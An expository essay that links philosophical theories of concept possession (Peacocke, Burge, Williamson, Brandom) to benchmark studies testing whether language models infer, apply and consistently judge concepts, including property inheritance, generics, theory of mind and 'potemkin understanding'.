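Robert Brandom imagined a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees a red thing. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but the person can also infer that the thing is coloured and isn't green, and if challenged, she can defend her report by pointing out that the thing is scarlet. The parrot infers nothing, so Brandom held that it responds reliably to red things but has no concept of red. Pepperberg's parrot Alex could name shapes as well as colours, but naming both does not amount to inferring one thing from another.

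A language model that has never processed an image can still write that scarlet things are red and that red things are coloured. A tester needs to find out whether the model draws these conclusions itself or reproduces sentences that people have written. The tester also has to choose which inferences to test, because a concept like red supports too many to test them all.

### The rules for "and"

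Christopher Peacocke answered the question of which inferences matter most clearly for a single concept, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). He held that what it takes to have a concept settles which concept it is, and he called a statement of what it takes a possession condition. Conjunction, which English speakers express with "and", is on his account the concept C that meets the following condition. To have C, a thinker must find inferences of three forms primitively compelling, and must do so because they have these forms:

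- from *p* and *q*, taken as two premises, to *p* C *q*;
- from *p* C *q* to *p*;
- from *p* C *q* to *q*.

A thinker finds an inference primitively compelling if she finds it compelling without having derived it from anything else or needing a further reason to accept it. The clause about form excludes someone who has only memorised thousands of correct examples. She might accept the step from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet" because she has seen it before, but not know what to infer from "the ladder is old and the mayor is asleep".

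The three forms also determine when a conjunction is true, provided that none of them ever leads from truth to falsehood. The first requires *p* C *q* to be true when *p* and *q* are both true. The second requires it to be false whenever *p* is false, since otherwise a thinker could infer a false *p* from a true *p* C *q*. The third requires the same for *q*, so together they cover all four combinations of truth values. Without the second and third forms, other concepts would also qualify. For instance, "or" obeys the first form, because "*p* or *q*" follows when *p* and *q* are both true, but *p* does not follow from "*p* or *q*", as the second form requires.

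### Concepts with no such list

Nobody has produced a comparable list for "robin". A robin is a bird, but so is a wren, so a list containing only that inference would not distinguish the two concepts. The inferences that would distinguish them have exceptions. For example, young European robins have speckled brown breasts instead of red ones. The inference that a robin can fly also has exceptions, since an injured robin may be unable to fly.

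The inferences that the concept of debt requires are no easier to identify. The inference from "Ana owes Ben £50" to "Ana ought to pay Ben £50" seems sound, but it is open to doubt if Ben has agreed to wait ten years, or if Ana lost the money to him in an illegal card game. Two people who disagree about whether she ought to pay a gambling debt are both still thinking about debts.

Philosophers have long looked for definitions of such concepts but have found few that other philosophers accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives knowledge as its main example. In 1963, Edmund Gettier showed that the traditional definition, justified true belief, was wrong or at least incomplete, and philosophers have not agreed on a replacement despite dozens of papers. Many psychologists turned instead to prototype theory, which holds that a thing falls under a concept if it has enough of the properties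 associated with that concept, even if no single property is necessary. The theory explains why people classify apples as fruit more quickly than they do plums, since apples share more properties with other fruit.

Peacocke's approach also needs a way to separate the inferences that belong to a concept from those that rest on ordinary knowledge about the things it applies to. For example, the inference from "it's a robin" to "it has a heart" could be part of the concept or something we learned about robins. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke*, a critique of his theory, argues that the distinction is dubious. The problem hardly arises for "and", because there are no facts about conjunctions to learn in the way there are facts about robins.

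### People who reject the obvious inference

People who seem to have a concept sometimes reject an inference that looks like part of it. Tyler Burge's best-known example, from 1979, is a man who has had arthritis for years. He knows that it stiffens the joints and that he has it in his wrists and fingers. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* retells the case, the man drops the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

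The patient takes himself to have been wrong about arthritis. If he had been using a concept of his own that covered thighs as well as joints, his belief would have been true and the doctor would have given him no reason to abandon it. So he had the concept of arthritis all along, although he did not accept the inference from "this is arthritis" to "this is in a joint". Burge used the case mainly to argue that a thinker's community helps to determine what he thinks, but it also counts against making this inference a condition of having the concept.

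Burge said that the patient understands "arthritis" incompletely. Timothy Williamson went further in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), describing speakers who seem to understand their words completely. Wikforss's *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* sets out Williamson's two main cases. In each, the speaker rejects the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen", which seems about as certain as any sentence.

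Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F. He has also come to believe, from reading things on the internet, that there are no vixens, so he denies that every vixen is a vixen. Stephen thinks that "vixen" is a vague word and that sentences containing vague words can fail to be either true or false, so he doesn't accept "Every vixen is a vixen" either. Each man would stand by his answer after careful thought, so neither has made a slip. In ordinary conversation they use "every" and "vixen" as everyone else does. Williamson adds that we can suppose they are experts whose odd views come from theory, not from ignorance of English.

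The logician Vann McGee is a real example. He has argued that modus ponens, the inference from "if *p* then *q*" and *p* to *q*, has exceptions. Most of his colleagues disagree, but they don't think he has failed to learn the word "if". Even Peacocke's list for "and" may be open to the same objection, since a logician could presumably have a theoretical reason to doubt one of the three forms.

### Clusters and degrees

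Williamson explains his cases by saying that a speaker can make up for being unorthodox on one point by being orthodox on many others. He concluded that understanding a word has no essential connection with accepting any sentences. Wikforss accepts the explanation but not the conclusion. She points out that Williamson always supplies a story to make sense of his speakers. If a man says his neighbour's three-year-old is an adult, he may have a conspiracy theory about children who pretend to be older or younger than they are. If he had no such theory and answered related questions in a similar way, we would conclude that he doesn't know what "adult" means. Burge made a similar point about a man who says he drinks orangutans for breakfast and probably means orange juice.

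Williamson replies that the background story is only a practical help to the rest of us in understanding the speaker. Wikforss answers that if this were so, a speaker could be unorthodox about everything and still be competent, which is very hard to believe. Her position is stronger, because the examples show that a speaker can do without any one inference, not that he can do without all of them at once. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* likewise notes that Williamson targets a *strict* link, on which someone understands if and only if she assents to one particular sentence.

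The remaining option is that having a concept requires drawing enough of a cluster of inferences. Suppose, to simplify, that ten inferences go with the concept of a debt and that any seven are enough for having it. Then 176 different sets of inferences would be enough, and two people who both have the concept may share only four. In real clusters, some inferences matter more than others and there is no exact threshold. Bealer analyses concept possession as a reliable pattern in a thinker's intuitions, and he can similarly allow for isolated lapses, because a reliable pattern can have exceptions.

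A cluster also allows for degrees. The arthritis patient has most of the cluster and his doctor has more of it. One can say that both fully have the concept but understand it to different degrees, or that having a concept is itself a matter of degree. Greenberg (2000), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, raises a problem for many theories of concepts. He argues that if using a concept in thought requires a disposition to make the right inferences, then a thinker must fully grasp a concept before having any thoughts with it, so the patient never had a belief about arthritis. A cluster theorist can reply that the required disposition falls well short of full mastery, but must then specify how far short it falls.

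Brandom has a different reply to Williamson. McCullagh (2011) explains in *How to Use a Concept You Reject* that Brandom defines possession of a concept by the inferences a person is *obliged or permitted* to make, not those she is disposed to make. A chess player who tries to move a rook diagonally is still playing chess, and her opponent can hold her to the rules. The patient can likewise be held to what he says, unlike Brandom's parrot. When he says that he has arthritis, he commits himself to having an inflamed joint, and he recognises this as soon as the doctor points it out.

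This reply answers the objection but makes the theory harder to test, because an experiment measures what a model does, not what it is obliged to do. The closest test would be to correct the model, as the doctor corrected the patient, and check whether it revises its other answers to match. Some of the corrections would need to be false, because a model that accepts every correction is only agreeing with the tester.

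McCullagh's own proposal is that accepting the inference a concept licenses may be necessary for applying the concept oneself, but not for describing other people's thoughts. His example is an old French slur for Germans which, on Michael Dummett's analysis, licenses the inference from being German to being cruel. People who reject that inference won't apply the word to anyone, but they understand what a bigot means by it and can think that he believes a German named Klaus is one. Testers of language models need the same distinction. A model that explains what astrologers infer from the position of Mercury may be reporting an inference that it would never draw itself when answering a question.

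### Inheriting properties from a kind

Anyone who learns that Luna is a cat can infer that she has a tail and is a mammal. Psychologists call this property inheritance, because an individual or a narrower kind inherits the properties of the wider kind it belongs to. In *COMPS*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) tested property inheritance in 22 language models with up to six billion parameters. Those models are long out of date, but the experiment is still a good example of how to rule out simpler explanations one at a time.

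The first version used familiar animals. The researchers compared the probability a model gave "can fly" after "A robin" and after "A penguin", and counted the model as correct if the probability was higher after "A robin". Across 13,888 such pairs, the models averaged 67.1% correct, where guessing would give 50%. They did much better when the wrong answer was something very different, such as a bottle for "can breathe", than when it was a similar animal.

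The second version introduced an invented word, as in "a wug is a robin, therefore a wug can fly". The models could not have memorised facts about wugs, yet they averaged 68.9%. A model could pass this version either by inferring that wugs inherit the properties of robins or by only associating "robin" with "fly", since both words still appear in the text. In the third version, therefore, a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin, and the model has to choose which of them can fly. The average fell to 59.2% when the sentence about the penguin came first, and to 47.2%, no better than guessing, when it came between the sentence about the robin and the conclusion.

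GPT-J, the largest of the 22 models, did worst. Even on animals whose properties it had got right in the first version, it scored 26.2 points below chance when the distracting sentence came second. It tended to give the property to whichever creature the text had mentioned last. So it had the information that robins fly and that wugs are robins, but it didn't combine them. Some of the models' correct answers also cannot have come from inheritance, because when models were wrong about the familiar animals, they were still right about the corresponding wugs 41.3% of the time.

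Misra and colleagues did not test people, who may also be distracted, and they gave the models no instructions or worked examples. The results are good evidence about how these models reached their answers in this setting. They also show why a score on the second version alone is not convincing, and many tests of inference resemble that version.

### Generalisations with exceptions

Inferences from a kind to its members are rarely certain. Someone who is told that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, and can reasonably withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In deduction, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises Γ also follows from Γ together with any further premises Δ. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and reasoning from defaults such as "Birds fly" lacks it.

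Linguists call sentences like "Birds fly" generics. A generic can be true despite exceptions, but its truth doesn't simply depend on whether most cases fit. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true although male ducks don't lay eggs, and "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false although most Canadians are. Much of what people know about robins or debts takes this form, so having the concept of a robin or a debt involves some grasp of when a generic applies to a new case.

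Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning. In one pattern, the premises are that birds fly, penguins don't fly, all penguins are birds, and Tweety is a penguin. The correct conclusion is that Tweety doesn't fly. Each pattern had 20 examples and a matching set about invented kinds, such as "zarpies" that live in the ocean. The models answered yes or no, and the researchers scored their answers against experts' judgments.

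On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus was right 96.5% of the time and one version of GPT-4 93.5%, while the GPT-3.5 models scored close to chance. Each model said yes to the ordinary examples about as often as to the invented ones, so familiar facts about birds do not explain the good scores. Asking models to reason step by step lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points among those that had scored above 75%, although both versions of GPT-4o improved. In some of the wrong answers, the model treated a single exception as refuting the generic.

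The researchers then asked whether the models took generics to mean "all". They posed matching questions in three forms. In the simplest pattern, about a cat called Chuck, the models on average gave the right answer

- 80.5% of the time when the premise was "Cats are cute" and the question was whether one can reasonably infer that Chuck is cute (yes);
- 25.1% of the time when the premise was the same but the question was whether this follows *deductively* (no);
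- 74.8% of the time when the premise was "All cats are cute" and the question was whether it follows deductively (yes).

So most models answered yes to all three. When the premises also denied the expected conclusion, the models correctly rejected it 87% of the time, so they were not just answering yes to everything. They may have read "Cats are cute" as "All cats are cute", or they may have ignored the word "deductively". Kirkpatrick and Sterken acknowledge both possibilities, and a yes-or-no answer cannot distinguish between them. A model might be much more confident that Chuck is cute after "All cats are cute" than after "Cats are cute", but still answer yes both times.

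Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, used a finer measure. They repeated a 2002 experiment in which the psychologist Susan Gelman and colleagues told four-year-olds and adults that "bears", "all bears" or "some bears" had an unfamiliar property, then asked whether a particular bear had it. Both children and adults were most likely to say it did after hearing "all bears", less likely after "bears" alone and least likely after "some bears".

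The original experiment used pictures, so the researchers tested ten models that process images as well as text. Like Gelman, they first checked that their subjects could follow the task. For each category, a model had to recognise the animal or object in five different pictures and deny seeing three others each time, which made 20 questions. The best model got all 20 right for 66% of the categories. The models also had to answer questions such as whether all the blocks on a table are red. Many tended to answer no even when every block was red. Only two models, the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, were nearly perfect with both pictures and text, and these two went on to the main experiment. If the researchers had kept the other eight, a failure to distinguish "bears" from "all bears" might have shown only that a model couldn't recognise a bear.

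The main experiment tested invented properties, such as being "daxable" or having "the T9 hormone", on 100 categories that both models had identified without error. The researchers measured the probability of "yes" as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". As with people, this share was highest for both models after statements about "all bears", lower after "bears", and lowest after "some bears", whether the question came with a picture or referred to "my bear" in words. The plain form ("bears"), known as a generic, supported weaker inferences about objects than about animals, which fits the fact that people mostly use generics about living things.

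The researchers also examined the larger model's activations. In the middle layers, sentences with "every bear" lay close to those with "all bears", and "certain bears" lay close to "some bears", so the model had grouped the sentences by the inferences they support and not just by their wording. But the researchers did not show that these activations produce the answers. The behavioural result is stronger evidence, and it counts against the idea that language models in general treat generics as universal. However, it covers only two small models from one family and measures relative confidence. It does not show whether either model would withdraw the conclusion if told about a bear that was an exception.

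### Inferences from what someone believes

Someone who has the concept of belief can infer what a person believes from her situation, predict what she is likely to do from what she believes and wants, and take her beliefs into account when judging whether she acted reasonably. Psychologists call these skills theory of mind. The three skills are easy to test separately, and language models have done much better on some than on others.

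*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) has three questions for each of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould. The second is whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould. For the third, the model is told that she paid and has to judge whether this was reasonable. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", so in this one a model has to infer that Mary can't see through the can. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators all judged sound.

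The latest version of the study covers 21 models. These are the scores of five of them, where guessing would give 50% on each question:

| Model | Is she aware of it? | What will she do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

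All five models nearly always recognised that the character was unaware, but they did much worse at using this. GPT-4o's 15.3% is far below what guessing would give, so it was consistently judging people like Mary as if they had known. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Asked to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the box contained a dangerous snake, that helping to carry it would risk a bite, and that the neighbour would therefore keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning never addressed whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

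The answer to the third question also depends on what "reasonable" means. One can say that buying the mouldy crisps was wrong, given the facts, but that Mary was not at fault, given what she knew. A model that judged the purchase by the facts would answer no even if it understood her beliefs. This may explain some of the low scores in the last column, but not those in the middle column, because what Mary will do depends on what she believes about the crisps, not on the mould.

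Gu and colleagues then reminded three models of their own answer to the first question before asking the other two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. So it could draw both inferences once it had the premise, but had mostly failed to bring up the premise unprompted. Camp draws a similar distinction between combining concepts when something prompts it and combining them at will. GPT-4o improved to 82.8% on behaviour but reached only 42.2% on judgment, so a missing premise explains fewer of its errors. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state barely helped any of the three. The specific reminder may have worked partly as a hint that Mary's awareness was relevant.

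In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026), Saxena, Janzen and Maaß tested three smaller open models on the same stories. They wanted to know whether such models lack the ability to reason from beliefs to actions or have it and fail to use it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgment. Gu and colleagues had recorded 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% for a model of the same name, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers. A reminder raised Llama's behaviour score to 63.2%. The reminder combined with brief training on one answered question about a similar story raised it to 69.7%.

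These gains show that the ordinary test understates what the model can do. They don't establish that it had the ability beforehand, because the reminder and the extra training both supply information, as Saxena and colleagues point out. When Llama was given the answered question in its prompt instead of being trained on it, its score on behaviour rose to 66.0% but its score on judgment fell to 14.0%. This makes it less likely that the help simply brought out a general understanding of belief that the model already had.

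The gap also varies between sets of stories. On OpenToM, which requires several steps of reasoning about who believes what, the three models did at most 8.5 points worse at applying mental states than at identifying them. On DynToM, which follows beliefs as they change over time, Qwen2.5-7B did 7.3 points better at applying mental states than at identifying them. A large gap on the supermarket stories is therefore not a fixed feature of how a model handles belief.

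Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5 was the newest model that Gu and colleagues tested, and the older DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview both clearly beat it on behaviour and on judgment. This suggests that general ability is a poor predictor of this skill.

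## Defining a concept and using it

In the supermarket stories, models usually recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould, but they often predicted her behaviour as if she did. Models can also define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o. The model correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then showed it a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" and asked for the missing last word of the third line. GPT-4o chose "soft", but when they asked whether the two words rhyme, it recognised that they don't.

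A teacher who heard a student give that explanation would expect the student to find a rhyme for "out". Mancoridis and colleagues try to explain why this expectation is reasonable for people and when it fails for models.

### Why a few exam questions are enough for people

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats a concept as a set of rules for deciding what falls under it. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to the concept. For the concept of a haiku, X includes poems and proposed definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function f from X to {0, 1}, where 1 means valid and 0 means invalid. Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct, and a person understands the concept if her interpretation is f\*.

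Nobody can check a person's verdict on every text in X. A few texts are enough for examiners because, according to Mancoridis and colleagues, people misunderstand concepts in a small number of systematic ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Let Fₕ be the set of interpretations that people can have, including the correct one, f\*. A keystone is a minimal set of texts S such that the only interpretation in Fₕ that agrees with f\* on all of S is f\* itself.

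Suppose for simplicity that people interpret "haiku" in only four ways, and that an examiner has four three-line poems with different syllable counts. In the table, a 1 means that someone with that interpretation accepts the poem as a haiku.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 | 5-8-5 | 6-6-5 | 5-7-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (f\*) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
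| Three lines with 17 syllables in all | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any three short lines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *A model's interpretation* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 5-7-5 and 6-6-5 poems together form a keystone. Anyone who thinks haiku are 5-8-5 will reject the first, and anyone with either of the other two misunderstandings will accept the second. So a person who judges both correctly must have the right interpretation, and the examiner doesn't need to show her the other poems.

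The model in the last row also judges both correctly, but it accepts the 5-7-4 poem. Nobody in the example interprets "haiku" that way, so the examiner had no reason to include a question that would expose the error. Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has potemkin understanding when it agrees with f\* on a whole keystone but not on every text. They call each text it gets wrong a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, which were façades built to look like real settlements.

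Let Fₗ be the set of interpretations that a model might have. The paper's main result is that a keystone is a valid test for models if Fₗ = Fₕ. This condition is stricter than necessary, since it is enough for every interpretation in Fₗ to also be in Fₕ. If Fₗ contains even one potemkin interpretation for a given keystone, passing no longer guarantees that the model understands the concept. Passing could still be good evidence if such interpretations were rare, so it matters how common potemkins are.

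Under the framework, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. But it may not follow that the model can do whatever else a person with that score could do. A similar problem arose with Winograd schemas, an older test in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. If a tree has fallen on a roof and someone must get "it" repaired, "it" is the roof, but if someone must get "it" removed, "it" is the tree. People decide by thinking about trees and roofs. But as Science News explained in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, a model's training text may mention repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees, and the model can use that as a clue.

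### Definitions and three kinds of use

To measure how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme (a near rhyme). Nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers used the definition of each concept as its keystone. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 each defined all 32 concepts, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

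They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had correctly defined, in three ways:

- classifying, where the model judged whether an example was an instance of the concept;
- generating, where it produced an instance that met some extra conditions, such as including the word "gravity";
- editing, where it changed or completed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

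The potemkin rate is based on the share of these questions that a model got wrong. Overall it was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (The conference version prints 0.44 for classifying, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.)

These rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers doubled only the error rate for classifying. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right on average, so they doubled that rate to make 1 mean "no better than chance". A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified between 27% and 28% of the examples. Tasks such as writing a sonnet can't be done by random guessing, so for the other two rates, 0.40 means that the models failed 40% of the time. Although classifying has the highest potemkin rate, the models made the fewest errors on it.

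*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the error rates and gives a table with every rate halved. The halved figures are correct for classifying, but are half the true error rates for generating and editing.

### What the errors show

The averages also conceal large differences between domains. These are the error rates of three of the models, with the doubling removed:

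| Model and domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, biases | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, biases | 33% | 18% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, biases | 41% | 18% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, game theory | 21% | 22% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, game theory | 18% | 100% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1, game theory | 9% | 63% | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors when it wrote or edited examples of psychological biases, although each writing task required it to illustrate two biases and avoid a third. It probably needed the concepts to do this. Yet it misclassified 31% of the examples of biases, which came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A classification counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three psychologists. In one post, a young man worries that his girlfriend is secretive and guards her phone,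 and the model had to decide whether he shows "naive cynicism", the bias of assuming that other people are more selfish than oneself. Competent people could disagree about this, so some of the models' errors are probably reasonable judgments that differ from the majority's.

The game theory answers are less open to dispute. Economics PhD students wrote the examples to classify, and programs checked what the models generated and edited. But the generating tasks required much more than knowing the concept. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. To show that it could use this concept, a model might have to build a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes. A person who knows what Pareto optimality is could easily fail this task. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 answers in the editing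 task, so the overall editing rate of 0.40 mostly reflects this domain.

The haiku questions have a similar weakness. After GPT-4o correctly defined a haiku, the researchers showed it a poem whose first line was a blank followed by "man", and asked what could fill the blank. Any suitable four-syllable phrase would have worked, but GPT-4o's answer did not. Language models process text in chunks that often span several letters, and have no direct access to how words sound. A model may therefore know that the line needs five syllables but miscount them. On the abilities view, the miscounting still matters, because a thinker who cannot tell five syllables from six cannot sort haiku reliably. But miscounting would also affect sonnets and limericks, and is a different problem from having a strange interpretation of "haiku". The framework cannot distinguish these problems because the function f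 records only verdicts, not the reasons for them.

### Would people do better?

The study does not test its assumption that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. The LessWrong critic calls the assumption "obviously wrong", because students memorise definitions and standard problems to pass exams without understanding the material. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) offers some evidence for this worry, noting that coaching raises IQ scores but makes them less predictive of how people do on other tasks. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), point out that psychologists and educators often distinguish understanding from rote memorisation.

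If people can recite "five, seven, five" without being able to recognise a haiku, the definition is not a keystone. If a model then defines haiku correctly but fails to recognise them, its failure would not be a potemkin in the formal sense, because a student who learned the definition by heart could fail in the same way.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection. They concede that we might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until she had applied it a few times. So they simulated larger keystones of the definition plus up to four correct classifications, and counted a model as understanding a concept if it then got ten more classifications right. The average share of concepts that the models understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added, a gain the researchers describe as modest.

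But ten out of ten is a demanding standard. If a model has probability *p* of getting each question right and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right with probability *p*¹⁰, which is 0.40 when *p* is about 0.91. A model or a person that answers nine questions in ten correctly on average would therefore fail this standard more often than not.

The researchers did not give the tasks to people, so we don't know how people would score. They relied on examples of errors that, in their judgment, nobody who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for "out" and "soft", but much less so for the Reddit posts and the payoff tables. The LessWrong critic also wanted a human baseline, but guessed that people would not make errors as often as 20–30% of the time.

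The study gives good evidence that these models could define a concept correctly and still fail to use it, so a tester should not credit a model with a concept only because it can define it. The evidence that the models' misunderstandings were unlike any person's is much weaker.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might misunderstand a concept but apply its own version consistently, like the person who believes in 5-8-5 haiku, or it might have no settled interpretation. To find out which was happening, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models (the original seven plus o1-mini and o3-mini) for five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether each one was an instance. This test does not depend on anyone else's labels. If a model offers "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and later denies that they are, one of its two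 answers is wrong.

The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The researchers doubled this rate to get an incoherence score of 0.22, where chance would score 1. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In game theory alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than chance.

Mancoridis and colleagues concluded that potemkins come from incoherence as well as wrong interpretations. This fits GPT-4o well but not DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself on only 2% of its own examples but misclassified nearly a quarter of the researchers' examples. A model's own examples are probably clearer cases than the researchers', which would explain part of the difference. But if DeepSeek-R1 misunderstood these concepts, it mostly did so consistently.

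The researchers also devised an automatic procedure that works for any subject. It starts with a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. If the model answers correctly, it has to write five related questions and answer them, then produce a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades all the answers without being told which were altered, and it should pass the originals and fail the altered versions.

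In one example, a model correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but it graded this answer as wrong. Across the nine models, the grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time, a rate the researchers doubled to 0.62.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" describes 0.62 as a lower bound on the potemkin rate, because a model that makes the same mistake when answering and when grading will pass its own wrong answer, and the procedure will miss it. But the bound holds only if every mismatch comes from misunderstanding the concept, and mismatches can have other causes. The model was told to pass an answer only if it was "completely correct", including its reasoning, so it might fail a good answer over a small detail. It might also try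 to insert an error but make a harmless change instead, and then be right to pass the altered answer. The results for o3-mini suggest that such causes matter, because it almost never contradicted itself about simple examples, yet its rate on this procedure was 0.66. The procedure may partly measure how well a model can plant and detect small errors.

### Newer models and more tests

The models in the potemkin study are now well behind the best ones. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports a related gap in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using a different task. The models had to work out the rules of invented physical worlds, rewrite the rules in a form they could apply, and make predictions. They passed 6 of 15 trials. Claude failed two of its five, both times because it stated a rule correctly and then dropped or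 distorted it when rewriting it. Fifteen trials are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that newer models can still state a rule correctly and then mishandle it.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) examined self-agreement on a larger scale. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with questions from five benchmarks in subjects such as medicine and finance. Each model named the concept a question relied on, which produced 491 concepts in all. For each model, they excluded the multiple-choice questions it got wrong, so ignorance of the answers does not explain the results.

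There were twelve tests. In each, the model had to produce something with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. Because guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others, the researchers rescaled the results. If *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *p*₀ is the rate expected from guessing, the score is (*p* − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₀), so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These are the average scores on the ten tests with yes-or-no judgments:

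| What the model had to produce and then recognise | Agreement |
|---|---|
| An example paired with at least one attribute it lacks | 0.91 |
| A valid example of the concept | 0.89 |
| A wrong answer with a wrong reason | 0.79 |
| An example paired with attributes it has | 0.78 |
| Properties that the concept reliably has | 0.77 |
| An invalid example of the concept | 0.67 |
| A right answer with a right reason | 0.66 |
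| A list of valid examples | 0.60 |
| A right answer with a wrong reason | 0.58 |
| A right answer with an incomplete reason | −0.08 |

In the other two tests, the model edited a multiple-choice question to change which option was correct, and then answered it. GPT-5.2 did poorly when it had to make "none of the above" the correct answer. It scored 0.13, meaning it chose that option only about 30% of the time. The score alone does not show whether GPT-5.2 answered badly or left one of the original options correct and then rightly chose it.

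Some of the disagreement seems to come from strict judging rather than a shifting grasp of the concept. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.23 on recognising attributes it had chosen as true of an example, and −0.48 on recognising its own lists of valid examples. But it scored a perfect 1.00 when the correct judgment was that at least one attribute did not fit. A judge that finds fault with nearly every list would produce this pattern. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge the opposite problem, a tendency to say yes, and note that separating it from self-consistency needs more work.

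The lowest score, on incomplete reasons, may partly reflect an unclear criterion. The instructions illustrate an incomplete reason with a question about which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime. The sample answer is 11, and the reason given is that it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. This reason leaves out a step as a proof that 11 is prime, but it is enough to choose the right option by elimination, so a model could reasonably call it complete or incomplete.

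### Consistency and medical mistakes

Developers increasingly have models check their own work, so it would be useful if more self-consistent models also made fewer mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether they do, using 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes from medical conversations between AI systems and patients. In one case, a patient with heart disease mentioned chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model discussed anxiety first and advised emergency care only if certain symptoms appeared, whereas the clinicians wanted it to give urgent safety instructions immediately.

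The researchers had to leave out Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer available. For the other nine models and 49 medical concepts, they calculated the share of the mistakes linked to each concept that each model reproduced. They then estimated how the log-odds of reproducing a mistake depended on two things, the model's accuracy on exam questions about the concept (*A*) and its self-consistency on the concept (*C*):

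log-odds = β₀ + β₁*A* + β₂*C*.

The estimate of β₂ was 1.116, which means that, with exam accuracy held equal, a model that scored 0.2 higher on consistency had about 25% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. If there were no link, a result at least this strong would occur about 4% of the time (*p* = 0.036). Higher exam accuracy, by contrast, went with fewer mistakes. Exam scores were therefore a better guide here than self-consistency, although the potemkin study gives reasons to distrust exam scores.

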